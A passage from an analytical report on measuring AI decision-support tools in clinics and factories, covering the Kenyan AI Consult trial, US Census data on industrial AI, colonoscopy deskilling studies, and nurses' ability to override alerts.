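Coaching is the most promising explanation for higher use. Staff or researchers at both Kenyan projects credited it, and use of AI Consult grew about twelvefold while the software stayed almost the same. Involving workers early is probably worthwhile too, but it doesn't guarantee that they will accept the system. The detergent project involved operators throughout development, and its camera was still covered with a sticker. The table lists ways an organization could test the main explanations.

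| Possible reason for higher use | Where it came up | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Training and coaching | Both Kenyan projects | Start coaching earlier at some sites, chosen at random |
| Less effort | AI Consult, detergent factories | Randomly vary whether advice opens by itself or on request |
| Reasons that users understand | Tata Steel, wastewater plant | Show the reasons in some weeks and hide them in others |
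| Early involvement of workers | Tata Steel, detergent factories | Compare many projects, since one plant can't introduce the same tool twice |
| Less tired or hurried users | SHAKED | In randomly chosen shifts, open the advice automatically after the fourth hour |

The coaching test would suit a company like Penda. The company could install a tool at all 16 clinics on the same day, coach staff at eight clinics from the first month and at the other eight from the fourth month, and compare the two groups' use of the tool in the third month. With so few clinics, the test would detect only a large difference, such as a rise from 4% to 47%.

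Such a test should also record what clinicians do after opening the advice. A manager can easily increase use by setting a target, but clinicians who open the tool only to meet the target may close it without reading the advice. Reviewers could take a sample of visits and count the mistakes in the first draft of the record that the clinician corrected after seeing the advice. If use doubles and the number of corrections stays the same, the extra use has taken up time without improving care.

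## Measuring the effect on patients and production

Even if people read the advice and correct their work, patients may not recover faster and factories may not produce more. The best test of this in primary care is the second randomized study of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Manufacturing has no comparable trial, but US Census Bureau surveys show how plants that use AI of any kind have performed.

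### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o and checked each visit automatically, and 51 to work without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 entered the main analysis.

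Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians then judged each reported problem, and a third settled disagreements. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had access to AI. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

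| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Higher rating for recorded diagnosis | | | Odds ratio 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Higher rating for treatment plan | | | Odds ratio 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
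| Higher rating for completeness of notes | | | Odds ratio 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Antibiotic spending per patient | $3.85 | $3.71 | $0.15 less ($0.04 to $0.25) |

The ratings, which come from the physicians' review of 2,000 visits, were substantially better with AI. If half of the diagnoses recorded without AI reached a certain rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% reached it with AI. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, mentions only this kind of result, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

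The researchers found no safety signal. Reviewers did not attribute any of the 27 hospitalizations or six deaths during the trial to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. The alerts also did not slow clinicians much. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the first randomized study, visits with AI were more than three minutes longer.

The saving on antibiotics was larger than the cost of running the model, about four cents per patient, and left 11 cents per patient to pay for building and maintaining the software. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial and compared several categories of medicine, so the saving needs confirmation.

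The trial was also more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

In the raw counts, patients did slightly worse with AI (odds ratio 1.08). The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests they did better. The main analysis adjusted only for the clinic and the clinical officer, so the reversal must come from adjusting for one or both of these.

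The AI group and the comparison group worked in different mixes of clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The eight clinics where the AI group had more patients than the comparison group accounted for 70% of the AI group's patients and 32% of the comparison group's.

If some clinics have sicker patients than others, such an imbalance can hide a benefit. In this hypothetical example, AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics but appears to raise it overall:

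| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Suppose AI lowered the odds of failure by 23% in every clinic. By a rough calculation, the real trial's raw totals would come out as they did if the failure rate without AI was about 3.4% in the eight clinics where the AI group had more patients and 1.3% in the other eight. That gap is large but possible for clinics in different neighbourhoods.

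The paper does not give failure rates for each clinic or explain the reversal, so the uneven spread of patients is a likely but unconfirmed cause. Adjusting for clinical officers may also have contributed, because it keeps a few officers with many patients from dominating the result.

The adjusted result deserves more weight because the raw one mixes the effect of AI with differences between clinics. However, the statistical model used for the adjustment may not fully remove those differences. Comparing patients only with others at the same clinic would be a useful check. The paper reports that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence.

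Balancing the groups within each clinic could have prevented most of the problem. The statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and the paper does not mention balancing by clinic. With about six officers per clinic, chance often produces lopsided groups. If a coin toss decided each officer's group, a clinic with six officers would have a split of five to one or worse 22% of the time. In the first study, Penda randomized clinicians within each clinic.

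### How many cases a trial needs

The trial could detect only a large effect. Its planners wanted an 80% chance of finding a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For a simple comparison of two percentages, the usual formula is

patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per arm.

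A cluster-randomized trial needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A clinician's 91st patient therefore adds less information than the first patient of a new clinician. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

In this formula, k is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the results of one clinician's patients. The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. Assuming ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.9 and each arm needs about 20,500 patients. That would take about 450 clinicians in total, and the trial had 103.

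| Failure rate without AI | Failure rate with AI | Patients per arm | Patients per arm with a design effect of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% | 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,800 |
| 4.0% | 3.0% | 5,300 | 10,100 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many patients. The researchers estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, a trial of this size had about a three in ten chance of reaching statistical significance. The result is weak evidence that AI Consult has no effect, but fairly good evidence that it does not halve treatment failures.

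Rarer outcomes require even larger trials. Detecting a 25% fall in hospitalizations and deaths would take about 60,000 patients per arm, even without clustering. The researchers considered extending the trial to study these outcomes but decided against it when simulations showed that it would need more than 100,000 patients. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, enrolled more than 100,000 women to study interval cancers, which affect fewer than two in 1,000.

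A factory can collect cases faster. It would need about 21,600 approved parts, or 43 shifts of 500, to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% in the share of approved parts that are defective. But clustering could make this sample far too small. If ten inspectors each approved 2,160 parts and only five of them had AI, the design effect with the same ρ would be 22.6. A better design would have every inspector work with AI on some randomly chosen days and without it on others, so that strict and lenient inspectors contribute to both arms.

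### Why better notes may not have helped patients

The low rate of treatment failure is the best-supported explanation. Most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician writes, and six in ten in the trial had a fever or an infection. In the first study, reviewing physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI, and Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool removed about 70 such errors per 1,000 visits. Suppose these rates held in the second trial and each of the 20 failures per 1,000 patients came from one of the 570 errors. If the errors the tool removed were of average danger, it would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.75%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 88,000 patients per arm. The true number of prevented failures could be higher if the alerts caught the most dangerous errors, or lower if many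 failures were not caused by errors.

The 14-day limit may also have hidden some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping to catch a possible heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medicine. If Njeri had sent the child home, two phone calls within 14 days might not have revealed the mistake. We cannot tell from one case how often this happens, and the trial's figures for slow-acting diseases give little sign of a delayed benefit. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and began treatment in 23 patients, compared with 5.5% and 36 patients for clinicians without it. These differences could be due to chance, but they do not favour AI.

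The explanation that care was already good without AI is less convincing. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and the researchers expect a larger benefit in clinics that do not. But if 57% of visits contained a treatment error, there were still many errors to correct. Penda's other quality work may have prevented the most dangerous errors, which would leave mostly harmless ones for the AI to find.

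The review of 1,000 red alerts also showed that clinicians ignored or only partly followed much of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians using the earlier version left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. A hospital that required clinicians to follow the advice might see a larger effect, but they would then have to follow it even when it was wrong.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. The physicians already approved of most red alerts, so a newer model would probably help most by flagging problems that the tool missed. But correcting harmless errors does not help patients recover, so a better model might again improve the notes without a visible change in recovery.

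As in the first study, care may have improved less than the notes did. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which can raise the rating of a treatment plan without changing what the patient receives. The researchers found no clear change in the specific treatments they checked. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. But this comparison included only 315 patients, too few to rule out a useful improvement.

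Finally, as in the first study, officers without AI may have learned from colleagues who had it. A configuration error also briefly gave some of them access to AI Consult, but it affected only 45 visits, too few to matter much.

### Other trials that measured patients' health

Other reviews also find more evidence of better processes than of better health. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight trials, decision support improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognized that a patient was getting worse. It reduced deaths in two of the ten. Only five of the trials tested AI, while the others tested conventional decision support.

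*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found six randomized trials published by the end of 2025, before the Kenyan one appeared. Two measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these two, a trial in 184 children with asthma. The software cut the time doctors spent reviewing each child's record from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but the children had about as many asthma attacks as before. The time saved is still valuable, but it is not evidence of better health.

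The evidence from cardiology is more hopeful. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomized trials, not all of them of decision support. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, usually a process outcome. The main outcome was death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease in only three trials, but all three found a benefit. These included GOLDEN BRIDGE II, the Chinese stroke trial, and the trial of heart-tracing alerts in Taiwan, where the rate of death within 90 days was 17% lower with the alerts (interval 1% to 30%).

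These successes suggest that proven benefits are scarce partly because of what researchers choose to measure. But three trials are a small and possibly favourable sample, since researchers may reserve large, expensive trials for the most promising tools. Ong and colleagues rated only seven of the 31 trials as having a low risk of bias.

Combining trials does not always add much evidence. Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of image-based decision support and found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events. GOLDEN BRIDGE II supplied 93% of the patients, so the pooled figure mostly repeats that trial's result. The pooled result also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out any one of the three trials. A second cardiology review, which EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* summarizes, pooled a wider set of trials and found 16% fewer deaths (interval 6% to 25%). In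 many of those trials, researchers could not hide from staff which patients had AI.

Ceccarelli and colleagues counted positive results in 11 of 15 trials of prediction and decision support. They noticed that the unsuccessful tools tended to add an interruptive alert or another risk score, while the successful ones were part of the normal workflow. In one trial with 288,832 clinical interactions, an AI system identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and later measures of care did not improve significantly.

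This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The reviewers formed it after seeing the results, and one of the clearest successes in their review also worked by prompting clinicians. In that trial of 20,506 patients, prompts based on predicted risk raised the share with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. The review's counts are also not entirely reliable, since its results for the 15 trials add up to 16.

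### Productivity in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence for manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a preliminary paper based on US Census data. They helped the Census Bureau write survey questions about AI for 2021 and followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. By 2021, about 23% of plants used some AI, usually for a small part of their work.

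The researchers describe a J-curve, in which performance first falls and later rises. They combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and compared it with total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. The table shows the estimated productivity loss for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use.

| Comparison | Loss of productivity | Main weakness |
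|---|---|---|
| Similar plants with more or less AI in 2021 | 1.33% | Plants may differ in ways the survey missed |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% | Something else may have changed when AI arrived |
| Plants whose AI use depended on local expertise | About 44% | Applies to only about 3% of plants and rests on a strong assumption |

The last estimate uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. Here, the variable is whether a plant's managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI and were less productive. If the managers' answer is related to productivity only through AI use, the effect of AI is the difference in productivity divided by the difference in AI use.

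Dividing by the small difference in AI use greatly magnifies both the modest productivity gap and any error in the assumption. The assumption could fail if, for example, managers who name expertise as a barrier have studied AI seriously and already run better plants. The researchers tested it in small-batch workshops and single-site firms, where the answer did not predict AI use. The answer did not predict significantly lower productivity there either, which is reassuring. Still, a loss of 44% is not a sensible forecast for an ordinary plant, and the researchers do not present it as one. The first two estimates are a better guide to the typical loss.

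Older plants had the largest losses, with an instrumental-variable estimate of 68% for plants at least 25 years old. As they adopted AI, these plants also dropped established management practices, such as having line workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. If an AI system replaces the whiteboard where workers report problems, the plant may lose information that was never in the AI system.

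McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to these abandoned practices, whereas the April 2025 abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* gave about one third. The two figures may describe much the same result, calculated differently. A 33% loss followed by a 52% loss makes a total loss of 68%, because the second loss applies only to what remains after the first. Dividing 33 by 68 gives a share of about half, but a logarithmic scale, which suits losses that compound, gives about 35%.

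Losses were smaller among firms expanding into new markets and among plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where an AI has plenty of similar data to learn from. For the youngest firms, the estimated effect on productivity was positive from the start.

Plants that adopted AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and reduced their workforce. The survey did not follow individual workers, so it cannot show who lost a job or whether they found another. Over a longer period, however, among firms using AI by 2017, each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth by 2021, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Sales and labour productivity also grew faster, and in younger plants the gain in labour productivity was about 2%.

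These later gains apply only to firms that survived until 2021. If AI pushed some weak firms out of business, the average for the rest would overstate the true effect. The researchers also do not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot tell how long the dip lasts or whether the later growth fully makes up for it.

The study measures AI adoption in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of decision support. Its index combines six uses, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, with technologies such as machine vision and self-driving factory vehicles. A camera that advises an inspector and a robot that sorts parts on its own can both raise a plant's score. The survey had no question about whether a person made the final decision. The average loss could therefore come mostly from automation, while decision support could have caused a smaller loss or even a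 gain. The data also predate the spread of chatbots based on large language models.

Asking who makes the final decision would help future surveys separate the two. A single plant can learn more by running a direct comparison, as the semiconductor maker did when it split one batch between machines. The Census results suggest that such a test should count unfinished goods and staff hours as well as defects, and continue past the first few months. Otherwise a plant might abandon a useful tool during the dip, or credit the AI with gains that came from a new robot.

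## Measuring the effect on workers and clinicians

A tool that helps patients or reduces scrap may still leave its users less skilled, more hurried or more exposed to blame. Researchers can measure at least six such effects, but most trials of decision support focused on decisions, patients and products.

| Effect | How to measure it | What the studies so far recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without the AI | Score people's unaided work before and after the AI arrives | Only the colonoscopy studies described below |
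| Workload | Cases per person, hours worked, reported effort | Radiologists' reading workload in Sweden, operators' reported workload in simulations |
| Pace | Time per case, cases per shift | Length of visits in Kenya, seconds per product in factories |
| Control over one's work | Rights to override, and whether people feel free to use them | How often people overrode advice, but not how free they felt |
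| Blame for errors | Complaints, discipline and legal claims | Nothing from live work, only an online experiment on reputation |
| Employment | Jobs, hours and departures | Surveys of whole plants, which found smaller workforces after AI adoption |

Pace is easy to record but hard to interpret. At Silverline, the time to check a cooker hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds. An operator who used to check 307 hoods in seven hours could then finish them almost two hours early, or check 413 in the full seven hours. The time per hood is the same in both cases, but finishing early makes the job easier, while checking more hoods may make it harder.

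Reported time savings can also leave out the new work a tool creates. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the unit's director says Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse testified that nurses must still check its work. Sofiya is not decision support, but the same problem arises with any tool whose output someone has to check.

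### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some of them, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI can mark suspected polyps on the live video for the doctor to judge.

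Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI once they have got used to it. Four Polish centres installed the AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those on AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to learn the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

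| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (11% to 47%). The number of advanced adenomas found, which are larger or more abnormal, barely changed, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a change of almost half in either direction.

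The last column of the table matters for trial design because comparing only AI-on and AI-off days would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. Yet doctors found adenomas less often on both kinds of day than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomized trials exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. A factory that alternates days with and without AI could make the same mistake unless it also measures performance before installing the AI.

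### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, so it cannot separate the effect of lost skill from that of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection.

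A heavier workload would likely lower detection on both AI-on and AI-off days, and detection was lower on both. But lost skill would produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of the loss. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped distinguish the two explanations, since hurried doctors would probably have spent less time, but the researchers had no record of it.

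The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and more of them were men. Having more men should have raised detection, because men have more adenomas, but younger patients have fewer. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may have missed smaller differences. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

A few doctors also had a large effect on the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two thirds of the total fall. Their sex may well be incidental, because their detection rate started very high and might have fallen towards the average anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest.

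Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their skill. Osmani doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose it in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less with AI help. A doctor who has learned to wait for a mark on the screen may search less even when no mark can appear. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. This shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals do nothing to preserve unaided skill.

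In a reply published with the letter, three of the study's researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, since the study gives good reason to measure AI users' unaided skill but is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

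| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A 31% fall like the one in Poland therefore looks unlikely for them, but a smaller loss is possible.

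The less experienced doctors are harder to assess, partly because three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also still learning their job, and on average about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Normal training could have hidden a loss caused by AI, or produced a gain that looked like learning from the AI.

The two studies also addressed different questions, since the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also used a different AI system and excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to the smallest polyps. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results did not come from opposing research groups.

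A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because AI stayed in use throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracks detection from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years, and doctors who had good rates at the start improved. They may have learned from the AI's marks, but three years of practice could have improved them anyway.

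The drop in red alerts at Penda may also reflect learning, but the software was still running, so the drop does not show how clinicians would perform without it.

### Testing for lost skill

A fair test needs a baseline, regular sessions without AI, and a comparison group that has not yet received the AI. A plant could give the AI to half of its inspectors, chosen at random, and to the others six months later. All of them would judge a set of parts with known defects alone before the start and a new set of equal difficulty at six months. Then

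effect on unaided skill = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the first and second average scores of the inspectors with AI, and C₁ and C₂ are the same scores for the inspectors without it. Suppose the average falls from 90% to 84% in the AI group and from 90% to 87% in the other group. The effect of the AI is then −3 points, and the other three points of the AI group's decline come from something that affected everyone, such as a busier season. A positive result would mean that people had learned from the advice.

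A further session after a month without AI would help to separate lost skill from a change of habit:

| Unaided score, compared with the other group | After a month without AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Recovers | A habit of waiting for the AI |
| Lower | Stays lower | Lost skill |
| Higher | Stays higher | Learning from the advice |
| About the same | About the same | No large effect either way |

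People concentrate harder when they know they're being tested, so the plant should also slip some known defects into ordinary work on days without AI. Inspectors who find defects in the announced test but miss them on the line still have the skill and have stopped using it.

Small plants would struggle to get a precise answer. By the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of defects found takes about 680 defective parts per group. With 20 inspectors in each group, each inspector would have to check 34 defective parts, plus a larger number of good ones. The design effect would increase the number of parts needed, as would comparing the change in each group's score instead of a single score from each group.

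Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Hospitals could use recorded colonoscopy videos for this, so that no patient goes without help from a working AI. Such practice would be useful even if the drop in performance without AI is only a habit, because a system can fail without warning. Mission Hospital in North Carolina lost power for several days during Hurricane Helene in 2024, and its staff had to keep records on paper.

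### Nurses under pressure from alerts

Unaided skill protects patients only if staff feel able to act on it. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived with very low blood pressure. An AI alert flagged sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. Hart refused, the charge nurse insisted, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

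In another case, the nurse followed an alert she was sure was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. Beebe believed that she needed a doctor's approval to override it and that she could be disciplined for a mistake. So she drew blood, which carries a small risk of infection, and the test was negative.

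UC Davis described its policy differently, saying that the steps after a sepsis alert are recommended rather than required, that nurses who disagree should use their judgment and contact the doctor, and that it disciplines nobody for an override unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts could be sincere. But a nurse who believes that an override needs permission will act accordingly, even if the policy doesn't require it. A hospital can find out what its nurses believe by asking them what they think would happen if they overrode an alert and turned out to be wrong.

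Hospitals do have good reason to insist on a quick response, because sepsis kills many patients and early treatment is critical. A policy could protect both sides by letting a nurse pause treatment and having a doctor come within a few minutes. In Hart's case, this happened only because a doctor was within earshot.

Having to respond to every alert can burden staff even when the alerts are fairly accurate. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That would be a good rate for alerts about a rare problem. But the hospital requires staff to check every alert at the bedside, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. If a shift had 12 alerts and each check took ten minutes, the false alarms would take up an hour. Kaiser said that it tests its tools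 rigorously and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions.

Hospitals sometimes agree with their nurses' criticisms of a device. UC Davis tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, for about a year. Beebe, a nurse there, found its alerts vague and said that nurses noticed the sickest patients getting worse before the device did. The hospital dropped it because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

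Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned that penalties for overriding AI would make people rely on it more.

These accounts don't show how common such conflicts are. National Nurses United, a union that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the AI, 34% needed permission and 31% were not allowed to. About 7% of all respondents therefore said that they had been prompted in this way and could not override the AI even with permission. In the union's 2024 survey of 2,300 members, 29% said they could not override AI with their own judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their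 contracts*. Nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and neither survey checked the hospitals' written policies.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), the most detailed recent account from critics of AI, describes a nurse who cannot find anyone able to override the hospital's scheduling software. The nurse is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, so the story illustrates the complaint without measuring it.

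### The right to override and the blame for errors

A nurse may get the blame for overriding good advice or for following bad advice. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, points out that agreeing with the AI can feel safer, because anyone who wrongly overrules it has to defend the decision. If so, people will override wrong advice less often (a lower o in the joint-accuracy formula), even when they can see that it is wrong.

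A California bill, AB 2575, would have addressed both kinds of blame. It would have let health workers override unsafe AI output without fear of retaliation, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. It would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the system, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 but signed a related bill, AB 1979, which protects clinicians' professional judgment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The law therefore lacks AB 2575's specific protections for those who disagree with the AI.

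KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had opposed the bill on clinicians' judgment because they said it defined AI too broadly and could cover widely used tools that other rules already regulate. The worry is reasonable because a patient record contains many simple warnings that nobody would think of as AI.

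Some nurses have negotiated limits on AI in their contracts. Mission Hospital's 2024 contract prevents the hospital from using AI without union approval, according to the union. The hospital did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also won such limits. None of these sources measured whether the clauses changed the number of overrides or patient outcomes.

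Hospitals can also involve staff before a dispute starts. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic help shape AI tools, though nurses had picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI a month earlier. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts bedsores and now trains colleagues to use it. A manager there says many nurses have adopted the tool, partly because of that nurse's involvement.

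### What factory workers said on video

There is less evidence about factory workers' experience. *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 85 frontline workers from six industries in Australia, the UK and the US kept video diaries for seven weeks. More than three quarters were dissatisfied with their training, and many didn't know how their jobs would change or whether they would keep them. One worker said it wasn't always clear "what decisions we're still responsible for". An operations manager said that when AI tools disappoint, "We feel like we're the problem."

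The study is unpublished, and its authors work for Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on introducing AI. Their article in Harvard Business Review does not explain how they chose the 85 workers. The diaries covered new technologies in general, so some complaints may concern robots or ordinary software. The diaries help show what worries workers, but the percentages may not apply to other factories.

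The article's recommendations include training workers on the line and letting them help design the tools. In its best example, operators at a food plant helped build a dashboard that recommends adjustments before waste occurs, and yield improved within weeks. But it gives no figures or comparison line, so the improvement may have come from the attention the line received.

Decision support may also erode operators' skills. A consumer goods company recorded how experienced operators adjusted a process that binds powder into granules, and built software that recommends the settings. The operators' work then shifted from adjusting the machine to monitoring it. The paper describing the software presents this as progress, and it may well make quality more consistent. But operators who rarely adjust the machine get less practice for when the software is wrong or offline. The company could have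 them run the process without recommendations for one shift a month and compare the waste with levels from before the software was introduced.

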